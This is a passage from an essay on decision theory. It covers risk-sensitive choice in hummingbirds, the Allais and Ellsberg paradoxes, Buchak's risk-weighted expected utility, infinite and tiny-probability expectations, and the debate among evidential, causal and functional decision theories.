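Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, offered birds three types of artificial flower that each gave 30 microlitres of sugar solution on average. One type always gave the same amount, one varied a little and one varied a lot. When the birds had two types to choose from, they preferred the constant flower to either of the others. When they had all three, they preferred the low-variance flower to the constant one, and the constant one to the high-variance one.

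No assignment of one fixed number to each type of flower fits this pattern, even though it is not a cycle. The pattern also fails Ahmed's test, at least if we treat the birds' tendencies as firm choices. Suppose a bird first had to choose between a patch with constant and low-variance flowers and a patch with constant and high-variance flowers. It would end up at a constant flower in either patch, though it would have chosen a low-variance flower if all three types had been available together. Bateson, Healy and Hurly (2002) write that the few attempts to test animals for this kind of consistency had all found violations, and they mention grey jays as another example.

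One possible explanation is that the birds' state differed between the two tests. According to the research group Cognition in the Wild's page *Risk Sensitivity* (2015), hummingbirds avoid risk more when rewards have been poor before or during a test. A hungry bird and a well-fed bird may rank the same flowers differently without either being inconsistent. But since all the flowers gave the same average amount, adding a third type would not by itself have made the birds hungrier or better fed.

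A second explanation is that the flowers on offer now tell a bird what it can expect later. Here is a made-up case. A bird visits two flowers before nightfall. The constant flower gives 30 units, the low-variance flower 20 or 40, and the high-variance flower 0 or 60, with even chances. A total below 60 is worth 0 to the bird, a total of at least 60 is worth 10, and a total of at least 70 is worth 14. If the bird makes the best second visit it can, its first visit has these expected utilities:

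| Flowers available | Constant first | Low variance first | High variance first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, low variance | 10 | 9.5 | |
| Constant, high variance | 10 | | 9.5 |
| All three | 10 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

A bird that maximises one fixed utility function over its daily total can have exactly the preferences that Hurly and Oseen observed. The low-variance flower is a better place to start when the high-variance flower is also available, because the bird can switch to it after a poor first draw. After a draw of 20, the high-variance flower offers an even chance of reaching 80, which is worth 7. Without it, the bird's best option is an even chance of reaching 60, which is worth 5.

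Biologists have shown that the same kind of reasoning can produce intransitive choices. Veit describes a 2007 model by Houston and colleagues in which an animal must survive the winter and can look for food in three ways that differ in the danger from predators and the chance of success. When its reserves are intermediate, the strategy that maximises its fitness includes intransitive choices.

Real hummingbirds may not plan like this, or even have habits that produce the same choices. An experimenter could check whether they go to a high-variance flower after a poor draw from a low-variance one, as the made-up bird should. But Morgan and colleagues (2012) found effects of a third option that are harder to explain in this way. When they gave hummingbirds flowers that differed only in sugar concentration, adding a medium option to a low and a high one increased the birds' preference for the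 high one, but adding a low option to a medium and a high one reduced it. A bird has no obvious need for weak nectar as insurance, so hummingbirds may judge a flower partly by comparing it with the others available.

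## Choosing how to combine utility with probability

Complete and transitive preferences over outcomes do not settle how to rank gambles. In the first example, Ben left his umbrella if he went by the average and took it if he went by the worst case, and he was maximising something either way. The case for the average depends on von Neumann and Morgenstern's other two conditions, independence and continuity. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which people tend to violate independence.

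### Two choices about millions

In the first choice, you can have 1 million dollars for certain, or a gamble with an 89% chance of 1 million, a 10% chance of 5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, you can have an 11% chance of 1 million or a 10% chance of 5 million. People commonly take the certain million in the first and the chance of 5 million in the second. Those who answer this way see no reason to risk a guaranteed fortune, but when they will probably get nothing anyway, a 10% chance looks almost as good to them as 11%.

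No utility function on money fits both answers. Write u₀, u₁ and u₅ for the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million. The first answer requires

u₁ > 0.89u₁ + 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀, so 0.11u₁ > 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀

and the second requires

0.10u₅ + 0.90u₀ > 0.11u₁ + 0.89u₀, so 0.10u₅ + 0.01u₀ > 0.11u₁.

These contradict each other whatever the three numbers are. A lottery with 100 tickets shows where the conflict with independence lies (prizes in millions):

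| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Second choice, 11% chance | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second choice, 10% chance | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option you take. Without those tickets the two choices are identical, and independence requires that a shared part not affect which option you prefer. (Savage's sure-thing principle is the version for acts instead of lotteries.) Someone who gives the common answers can reply that the shared part does matter, because in the first choice, drawing ticket 1 after gambling means having thrown away a certain million.

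Textbooks often report that most people answer this way. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments and concluded that the effect is fragile. It tends to appear when the prizes are huge and imaginary, and to reverse when the risky option splits the 11% evenly between the top prize and nothing. Even in the experiments with the clearest effect, about a third to two thirds of participants gave Allais's combination. In one laboratory test the paper describes, which used small real prizes, only 6 of 74 people violated expected utility in either direction.

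For a definition of rationality, whether people stand by these answers matters more than how often they give them. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, asked participants which conditions they wanted their decisions to satisfy, then showed them where their choices broke those conditions. Many revised their choices to fit. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, let everyone revise, including people who had not endorsed a condition beforehand. Of the violations they could classify clearly, about 70% were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choice and ultimately did not endorse the condition. The 70% is probably not typical, because they had picked lotteries in which people could break the conditions to avoid regret. But the result makes it hard to argue that every violation is a slip that people would correct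 on reflection.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Expected utility theory can explain caution about money only by assuming that each extra dollar adds less utility than the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup for certain to an even chance of two cups or none. One cannot tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. The theory has to give both of them the same declining utility for coffee, although only the first drinker values the second cup less.

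Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, gives the second drinker's attitude a term of its own. List an act's outcomes from worst to best as x₁ to xₙ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

where pᵢ is the probability of getting xᵢ or something better. The agent starts with the utility she is sure of and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of her chance of getting it. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with an even chance of happening counts for only a quarter of its size.

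Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, uses a character called Rhoda who has r(p) = p². Suppose that nothing, 1 million and 5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for her. Allais's options then come out as follows:

| | Expected utility | Rhoda's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million for certain | 1 | 1 |
| 89%, 10% and 1% gamble | 1.09 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| 11% chance of 1 million | 0.11 | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 |
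| 10% chance of 5 million | 0.2 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |

She takes the certain million and then the 10% chance of 5 million, as people commonly do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would take the riskier option both times.

The extra function also lets someone refuse small bets without being absurdly cautious about large ones. Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximiser would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at any level of wealth, she must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large. Suppose Rhoda values every dollar equally. She refuses the small bet, which is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −$47.50 to her. But she accepts the large one if the prize is more than $3,000, because at $3,000 it is worth −1,000 + 0.25 × 4,000 = $0.

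Under Buchak's rule, utilities and probabilities alone don't determine what someone should do, so two people who agree about both can rationally choose differently. A definition of rationality that uses the rule therefore has to specify what fixes r as well as what fixes u.

### A bonus that Rhoda turns down

Briggs (2015), in *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, objects that preferences like Rhoda's can lead her to adopt a dominated plan, one that some available alternative beats in every state of the world. In a version with numbers, Rhoda faces the first Allais choice, but before choosing she can find out whether her ticket is among the first 11. If she agrees to find out, she gets a small bonus, worth 0.001 on top of the utility of whatever she wins.

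If she learns that her ticket is one of the other 89, it doesn't matter what she chooses. If it is among the first 11, she will have to choose between a certain million and a 10/11 chance of 5 million. The gamble will then be worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, so she will take it. Looking ahead, she values her plans like this:

| Plan | Rhoda's value beforehand |
|---|---|
| Listen, then take the million regardless | 1.001 |
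| Refuse to listen and take the million | 1 |
| Listen, then gamble if the ticket is among the first 11 | 0.9911 |

She likes the first plan best, but she foresees that if she listens she will follow the third. So she refuses the information and the bonus. Whichever ticket comes up, she is worse off by exactly the bonus than if she had listened and kept the million. An expected utility maximiser avoids this loss because learning that the ticket is among the first 11 cannot reverse her preference between the two options. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* defends independence with an argument of this kind, which is similar to the money pump argument against cyclic preferences.

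Buchak replies that it depends on whether Rhoda can bind herself. If she can settle on a plan and carry it out, she listens, collects the bonus and keeps the million. If she can't, the best plan was never available to her, because she could not choose all of it at any one moment. Her earlier and later selves are then like two people who each do the best they can given what the other will do, and reach a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. On the standard view, neither of them is irrational. Buchak admits that someone who accepts her rule cannot hold both that agents should treat their later choices as fixed and that rationality applies to the agent over time.

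The reply that Rhoda can bind herself seems better, since it is odd to excuse her by saying she was a different person five minutes ago. But it requires her, after she hears about her ticket, to choose an option worth 1 over one worth 1.65. The rule then has to rank whole plans, and a definition that applies it separately to each act is still open to Briggs's objection.

Briggs also points out a practical loss. An expected utility maximiser can average one part of a complicated decision and treat it as a single outcome. In Briggs's example, someone considers buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a topping. Buchak answers that Rhoda can consider the cursed cases separately, because every cursed yogurt is worse than every uncursed one. But she can't separate the cases with a topping from those without, because each group has outcomes at both ends of her ranking. Buchak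 suggests that this makes Rhoda "appropriately discriminating". That is fair in this example, but in a long decision she would have to rank all the outcomes before she could simplify anything.

### Making Rhoda an expected utility maximiser again

A defender of expected utility can argue that the common answers are consistent with it. Getting nothing after giving up a certain million feels worse than just getting nothing, so perhaps the two are different outcomes. If "nothing, and regret" has a low enough utility, the common answers maximise expected utility. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *How Valuable are Chances?*, make another defence possible by questioning whether the earlier chance of an outcome must stop mattering once you know whether it happened. If the earlier chance can still matter, getting nothing after a 99% chance of a fortune may be worse than getting nothing after a 10% chance.

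Richard Pettigrew, who proposed averaging over a person's past and future selves, has a systematic version for Rhoda. He describes each outcome together with the act that led to it, and adjusts its utility so that ordinary averaging gives the same total as her rule. For the gamble in the first Allais choice, the adjusted utilities are 0 for nothing, 1.09 for 1 million and 0.2 for 5 million, and

0.01 × 0 + 0.89 × 1.09 + 0.10 × 0.2 ≈ 0.99.

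Buchak objects that the adjusted utilities don't correspond to anything in Rhoda's preferences. Winning 5 million has a lower adjusted utility than winning 1 million in the same gamble, though she would much rather have the 5 million. The order of the adjusted utilities also depends on the zero point of the utility function, which is arbitrary. Utilities of 10, 11 and 12 represent Rhoda as well as 0, 1 and 2 do, but they give adjusted utilities of 19.9 for winning nothing, 11.99 for 1 million and 1.2 for 5 million, so winning nothing ranks highest.

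On the summary reading of utility, this need not trouble Pettigrew, since his numbers are meant only to reproduce Rhoda's ranking of acts. On the mental reading the objection is serious, because one number now combines how much she wants something with how she feels about risk. The redescription doesn't change what she does on either reading. If "maximises expected utility" covers her, it no longer rules out the common pattern, and a definition still has to say how to get from the utilities of ordinary outcomes to a choice.

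Another of Pettigrew's arguments treats an act's value as an estimate of the utility it will turn out to have. Suppose one bet pays 100 units of utility if a coin lands heads, and another pays 100 if it lands tails. An expected utility maximiser values each at 50, and Rhoda values each at 25. Whichever way the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 2,500 + 2,500 = 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 5,625 + 625 = 6,250 for Rhoda. Buchak replies that an act's value is for comparing it with other acts and isn't a forecast, and that Rhoda has reason to care more about errors in bad cases. Her reply seems right, although she concedes that nobody who accepts her rule can see an agent as simply trying to estimate accurately what acts are worth.

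### When there is no single probability

Rhoda's rule still needs a probability for every outcome. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. You draw one ball and win $100 if its colour matches your bet.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
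| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most people appear to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on black or yellow to a bet on red or yellow. If they act on a single set of probabilities, the first preference means that they think red is likelier than black. The second means that they think black is likelier than red, since yellow wins on either bet. Buchak's r can't reconcile the two preferences, because it never gives a larger chance less weight than a smaller one.

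One rule that fits these preferences calculates an act's expected utility under every set of probabilities that the evidence allows, then ranks acts by the lowest result. If $100 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, a bet's expected utility is its chance of winning. The lowest expected utilities of the four bets are therefore 1/3, 0, 1/3 and 2/3, which match people's preferences. This rule is less cautious than comparing worst outcomes, which would rank all four bets equally because any of them can lose.

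The rule can also change what Ann does with her umbrella. Suppose she knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6. The expected utility of leaving the umbrella is then between 4 and 7, and that of taking it is 5. If she uses the midpoint, 0.45, leaving it has an expected utility of 5.5, so she leaves it. If she compares the lowest expected utility of each option, she takes it, because leaving it could be as low as 4.

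The rule is very pessimistic. It values a free bet on black at 0, so someone who follows it would rather have one cent. Ellsberg considered using a weighted average of the worst expectation and the expectation based on a best estimate. If the best estimate is that black and yellow each have a chance of 1/3, and the two expectations get equal weight, the bet on black is worth 1/6 and the bet on red or yellow 1/2. Someone who follows this rule still has the usual preferences and would rather have the bet on black than the cent, but a definition of rationality then has to specify the weight too.

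Under worst-case reasoning, choices also depend on how decisions are grouped. Suppose one ticket pays $100 on black, another pays $100 on yellow, and each costs $10. If utility is proportional to money, each ticket has a worst-case expectation of −$10, so someone who considers them one at a time buys neither. Together they cost $20 and have a 2/3 chance of paying $100, so the pair has an expectation of about $47 whatever the mix of black and yellow in the urn.

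The urn makes it clear which probabilities to consider. It is less clear in an example of Adam Elga's, where a stranger takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and you have to say how likely the next item is to be toothpaste. If every probability from 0 to 1 is allowed, the worst expectation of any bet on toothpaste is just its worst outcome. With the urn, it also seems reasonable to treat black and yellow alike and give each a chance of 1/3, which would make someone indifferent between the two bets in each of Ellsberg's pairs. The worst-case rule is easier to defend when the person offering the bet also filled the urn and may have guessed which colour you would choose.

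### Infinite expectations and tiny chances

Even with exact probabilities and no special aversion to risk, averaging utilities by probability can fail. Suppose eternal life has infinite utility, as in Blaise Pascal's argument for wagering on God. A one-in-a-trillion chance of it also has infinite expected utility and so beats $10 for certain. This violates continuity, which requires that some chance of eternal life, with nothing otherwise, be exactly as good as the $10. A theorist can drop continuity and rank acts first by their chance of eternal life, using ordinary goods only to break ties. But almost any act might change that chance slightly, so ordinary goods would hardly ever affect the choice.

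Finite utilities cause similar trouble if they have no upper limit. In the St Petersburg game, which Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and you win $2ⁿ if that happens on toss n. The expected prize is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which is infinite, though few people would pay even $50 to play. Daniel Bernoulli's idea that extra money matters less to the rich solves this version. If the utility of a prize is its logarithm, the game is worth only as much as $4. But if the prizes are 2ⁿ units of utility instead of dollars, the expectation is infinite again.

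Infinite expectations also prevent some obvious comparisons. Adding $1 to every prize in the original game clearly improves it, but both versions have the same infinite expected prize. In the Pasadena game, the prizes alternate between gains and losses, and multiplying each by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. These terms can add up to any total, depending on their order, so the game has no expectation. Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two acts state by state and averaging the differences. His rule ranks either game higher when every prize is raised by $1. It still can't rank the Pasadena game against a fixed sum, because the differences again have no definite total.

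Pascal's mugging doesn't need an infinite game. In Nick Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a vast reward tomorrow. Suppose the wallet is worth 10 units of utility and Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance that the mugger will keep his word. If the mugger promises 10¹⁸ units, his promise has an expected utility of 1,000. Pascal could reply that bigger promises are less credible. If the chance of getting N units were 1/N², for example, a promise of N units would have an expected utility of only 1/N. But someone whose doubts always grow this fast may still not believe that she can affect a vast number of people even when the evidence is overwhelming.

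Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero, an idea that goes back to Nicolas Bernoulli. If Pascal ignores every chance below 1 in 1,000, he keeps his wallet, and the St Petersburg game with prizes in units of utility is worth 9, because only the first nine tosses count. One problem is that the result depends on how finely he divides the possibilities. A 1 in 500 chance of disaster counts, but if he lists ten equally likely kinds of disaster separately, each has a chance of 1 in 5,000 and he ignores them all. Small risks also add up. A driver who ignores a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious crash on each trip has about a 63% chance of at least one serious crash over 10,000 trips.

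Limiting utility itself avoids these problems and keeps both independence and continuity. If no outcome can be worth more than 1,024 units, the St Petersburg game is worth 11, and a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of anything is worth almost nothing. But this requires people to be very timid near the limit. Suppose that N years of happy life have a utility of N/(N + 100), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Ten thousand years are then worth slightly more than 0.99, so someone who is sure of them should refuse to swap them for a 99% chance of a trillion years, or of a life of any length.

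## Choosing how acts are connected to outcomes: evidential, causal and functional rules

For Ann and her umbrella, it made no difference how one read the words "on the supposition that the agent does A" in the formula for expected utility. But when an act is a sign of something it doesn't cause, two people with the same utilities and beliefs who read those words differently can both maximise expected utility and do different things.

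The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box, or both. Someone who gets 99% of such predictions right has already predicted your choice. She put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Nobody can now change what is in the boxes.

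Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, work through the problem for two agents called Eve and Carl. Both care only about money and value every dollar equally. Suppose that neither has decided yet. Each sees an even chance of taking one box, and so an even chance that the opaque box is full. Eve follows evidential decision theory and Carl follows causal decision theory:

Evidential: EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

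Causal: EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(A)) × U(o)

P(o | A) is the probability of outcome o after learning that the agent does A. P(o | do(A)) is the probability of o if an outside intervention set the act to A, changing only the act and what it causes.

| | Eve (evidential) | Carl (causal) |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,000 |
| Both boxes | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | 0.5 × 1,001,000 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 501,000 |

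Eve takes one box and Carl takes both. Carl would take both however likely he thought the opaque box was to be full, because he uses the same probability in both of his calculations and the second box always adds 1,000.

Eve doesn't need a very good predictor. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, writes R for the predictor's accuracy and derives the point at which the evidential rule switches. One box is better if

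R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which simplifies to R > 0.5005. A predictor who is right 51% of the time is enough to set the two rules against each other.

The main attraction of Eve's rule is that it gives the figures a sensible onlooker would expect. Once Carl has decided, he knows that the predictor probably foresaw his choice, so he expects to leave with about $11,000, not $501,000. He also knows that most people who take one box leave rich. How much that should count depends on whether one is judging acts or dispositions, which is a later question. The two rules agree whenever an act causes everything that goes along with it, as in most everyday decisions. A definition that doesn't specify which rule to use will therefore look complete until somebody applies it to a case with a predictor or a common cause.

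### Dominance and the smoking lesion

Carl's best argument is dominance. The opaque box is full or empty, and either way he gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Nozick imagined a friend behind the boxes who can see into the open back of the opaque one. The friend isn't allowed to speak, but Carl knows the friend would advise him to take both boxes, whether the opaque one is full or empty.

The smoking lesion problem also supports Carl. It imagines a world where smoking does not cause lung cancer, but a lesion causes both the cancer and a taste for smoking, so that 99% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get the disease. Smoking is worth $1,000 to Eve and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. As before, she calculates an expected value of $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, so she refrains, although this does nothing to protect her. Carl smokes, and Neal knows of nobody who thinks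 he shouldn't.

Defenders of the evidential rule answer with the tickle defence. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, Eve can notice whether she wants to. Once she has noticed, smoking is no further evidence about the lesion, so the evidential rule also permits her to smoke.

Neal blocks this answer by changing the story. Everyone now knows the facts and has an equally strong desire to smoke, but the lesion affects how people make decisions, so that those who have it tend to reason like Carl. Eve's desire to smoke no longer tells her whether she has the lesion, so she refrains again. The philosopher Ellery Eells had ruled out such cases because he held that rational people would all use the same decision rule. Neal replies that the people in the story need only be trying to be rational, and that fifty-seven years of argument over Newcomb's problem show how much such people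 can disagree. This reply seems fair, though the story is now very unlike anyone's experience of smoking.

Yudkowsky and Soares side with Carl about the lesion but think philosophers should drop the example. If everybody reasoned like Eve, nobody would smoke, and the correlation that frightens her would not exist. They prefer a case about blackmail. Eve has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether it is true, then sends Eve a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of these holds:

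- The house is sound, and Eve will pay when she gets the letter.
- The house has termites, and Eve will not pay.

The letter explains all this. Given that it has arrived, paying is a sure sign that the house is sound and refusing is a sure sign of termites, so Eve compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000 and pays.

Eve's payment does nothing about termites. Suppose that 1% of houses like hers have them. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, so she loses 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990 on average. Someone who would refuse loses only the $10,000 that the termites cost on average. Noticing her own desires doesn't help Eve here, because her desires don't explain the correlation. She is right that everyone who gets the letter and pays has a sound house, but their houses would have been sound anyway. The predictor can keep collecting $1,000 from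 these people while giving them only good news in return.

### Death in Damascus

The causal rule has trouble when no act dominates. Allan Gibbard and William Harper took their example from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo.

Yudkowsky and Soares give Carl this problem. Death predicts perfectly where he will be. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 to him and fleeing costs $1,000. If q is the probability he gives to Death's being in Damascus, his sums are

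Stay: (1 − q) × 1,000,000

Flee: q × 1,000,000 − 1,000

Under the causal rule, fleeing is better if q is above 0.5005, and staying is better if it is below. This means the rule favours whichever act Carl does not expect to choose. If he expects to stay, he thinks that Death will be in Damascus, so q is close to 1 and he should flee. If he expects to flee, he thinks that Death will be in Aleppo, so q is close to 0 and he should stay.

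James Joyce, a leading defender of the causal rule, lets Carl keep revising his probabilities until he is indifferent. This happens when he thinks he has a 50.05% chance of staying and a 49.95% chance of fleeing, which makes both options worth 499,500 to him. Carl then stops wavering, but he acts as if he had about an even chance of living, even though he knows he will die wherever he goes.

The mismatch can harm Carl. Suppose that for $1 he can buy a coin so random that even Death can't predict how it will land. If he lets the coin choose the city, he really does have an even chance of surviving. But by his calculation, tossing it is worth 0.5 × 499,500 + 0.5 × 499,500 = 499,500, the same as not tossing it. He therefore doesn't buy the coin, and he dies because Death has predicted which city he will choose.

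A defender of the causal rule can say that the man in the story is in a hopeless position because, wherever he goes, he would have lived in the other city. That explains the wavering, but not why Carl turns down the coin, which seems a plain mistake by his own beliefs. Eve is certain to die whether she stays or flees, and fleeing also involves a camel ride, so she stays if there is no coin and buys the coin if it is on offer.

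Eve's evidential rule can also recommend different choices depending on what she already expects to do. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, she can take either $1 or $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes people do the opposite of what they would otherwise have done, and then they need a $1,000 check-up. If Eve is nearly sure that she will take the $1, taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray had hit her, so she values it at $100 − $1,000 = −$900 and takes the $1. If she had been nearly sure of taking the $100, the same reasoning would have led her to take that. Carl, who follows the causal rule, takes the $100 whatever he expects.

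### The decision as the output of a function

Eve goes wrong when a correlation is mere coincidence or has a common cause, and Carl goes wrong when he ignores a prediction that he knows to be accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, designed functional decision theory to treat the two kinds of correlation differently. Their agent Fiona reasons in four steps:

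1. She thinks of her decision as the output of a fixed function, f, which takes what she has observed, x, and returns an act.
2. She asks what else in the world depends on that output. Her own movements do, and so does anything that runs the same function or models it accurately.
3. For each possible output she imagines that f returns it, changes everything that depends on the output to match, and holds the rest of the world fixed.
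4. She picks the output with the highest expected utility.

In symbols,

EU(A) = Σ P(o | do(f(x) = A)) × U(o)

Fiona's formula is the same as Carl's, except that she imagines setting the result of a calculation wherever it occurs, instead of one physical act.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link in the second step subjunctive dependence. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the globe are adding 6,288 and 1,048. If one shows 7,336, you can be confident that the other does too, because both results depend on the same sum, even though neither calculator affects the other. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, so if one were green, the other would still be pink.

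In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accurate model of how Fiona decides works like the second calculator. If f returns "one box", the model very probably returned it too, so the opaque box is 99% likely to be full and the output is worth 990,000. If f returns "both", the box is 99% likely to be empty and the output is worth 11,000. Fiona therefore takes one box. She gets the same figures as Eve, but without treating every correlation as a reason to act. A lesion doesn't model anybody's decision, so her chance of cancer is the same whether she imagines f returning "smoke" or "refrain", and she smokes.

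| | Eve (evidential) | Carl (causal) | Fiona (functional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | one box | both boxes | one box |
| Smoking lesion, if she can't notice a craving | refrain | smoke | smoke |
| Termite letter | pay | refuse | refuse |
| Death in Damascus | stay | no stable choice | stay |

Fiona also differs from Eve and Carl in how she treats what she sees. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if the predictor expects an agent who sees the million to leave the $1,000 behind. When the million is there, Eve and Carl both take everything, since they know what the boxes contain. Fiona still leaves the $1,000, because she is deciding what f returns when it receives the sight of a full box, and the predictor worked that out before filling it. If f returns "one box", its value is 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 990,010,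 assuming that she would take both if the million were missing. If it returns "both", its value is 11,000. Paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem, discussed later, has the same structure.

The third step has a gap. If f in fact returns "one box", that is a mathematical truth, so imagining that it returns "both" is like imagining that 6,288 + 1,048 is not 7,336. Carl's rule needs a map of what causes what, and statisticians know a good deal about drawing one from observations and experiments. Nobody has a general method for drawing Fiona's map, which has to show what would change if a piece of mathematics came out differently. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

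### Bomb and other objections

The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks the theory fails even if somebody fills the gap. His best-known case, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, also has two boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left only if she predicted you would take Right, and her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she predicted Right and so put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever predict your choices again.

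Eve and Carl pay the $100, but Fiona takes Left. She reasons that if f returns "Left", the simulation almost certainly returned it too, so there is almost certainly no bomb. She compares a certain loss of $100 with a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning, and prefers the risk unless burning is worse for her than losing $10²⁶. Yet she has read the note and knows that the bomb is there. MacAskill objects that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the one that is best for her, and that a decision theory should meet this requirement before it addresses uncertainty.

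Defenders reply that Fiona's policy is very good, since only about one in a trillion trillion people who would take Left finds a bomb, and the rest save $100. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests describing her choice as cooperation with her past self, which would recommend the same acts without presenting them as a discovery about decisions. This makes Fiona easier to understand, since people sometimes keep a commitment even when it harms them greatly. But it gives up the claim that taking Left is the best way to get what she now wants.

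One can also question the set-up, because it doesn't say whether the simulated chooser saw a note. If she did not, "no note" and "a note that reports a bomb" are different inputs to f, so Fiona can return "Left" for the first and "Right" for the second. The predictor will then almost always leave Left empty. If the predictor errs and puts a bomb there, Fiona reads the note, takes Right and pays only $100. But if the simulated chooser read the same note, Fiona still has to take Left and burn, and it is hard to see this as the right act, whatever one thinks of the policy.

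Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's article for a philosophy journal, makes a similar complaint with smaller stakes in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his example, a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay $1. Fiona refuses, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz answers that you are already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed isn't among your options. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept such verdicts. In their version, the payment is $1,000, exposure costs $1,000,000, and 0.09% of the time the blackmailer wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × 1,000,000 = $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so Fiona refuses even after she receives the blackmail letter. If the error rate were 0.11%, she would pay. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

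He also doubts that Fiona does better overall. In a case he calls Procreation, a man is glad to exist but knows that having children would make him miserable. The man believes that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. Suppose he values a childless life at 20, a life with children at 10, and never having lived at 0. If he follows Carl's rule, he takes his existence as given, compares 20 with 10 and stays childless. If he follows Fiona's rule, he supposes that were f to return "no children" for him, it would have done so for his father too, and he would never have been born. He therefore compares 0 with 10 and has children.

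In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, Heighn replies that Procreation is unfair because it penalises people for following functional decision theory rather than for what they choose. An opponent answers that these people could do better by following causal decision theory, and Heighn says that the choice was whether to have children, not which theory to follow. The complaint of unfairness is weaker than it looks, because the father's decision affects his son in the ordinary way and nobody in the story penalises anyone for holding a theory. The son loses out because his own rule makes him count an effect that his choice can no longer have.

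Schwarz has a different explanation of why refusing blackmail can leave someone better off. Someone who follows the causal rule but hates giving in more than he fears ruin will also refuse, and blackmailers will learn to leave him alone. Changing the utility function instead of the rule can therefore bring many of the benefits of the functional rule. This wouldn't help an agent who wants only money, but few people want only money.

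Other objections concern what the theory means. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. If Fiona reasoned like that, she could suppose that f returns "both" and conclude that the opaque box is empty and also that it is full. Schwarz adds that the standard representation theorem for causal decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares hoped to borrow, requires that if we suppose an agent chooses an act, the act takes place under that supposition. But in the blackmail case, when Fiona supposes that f returns "refuse", she concludes that she probably never gets the letter and so never refuses anything.

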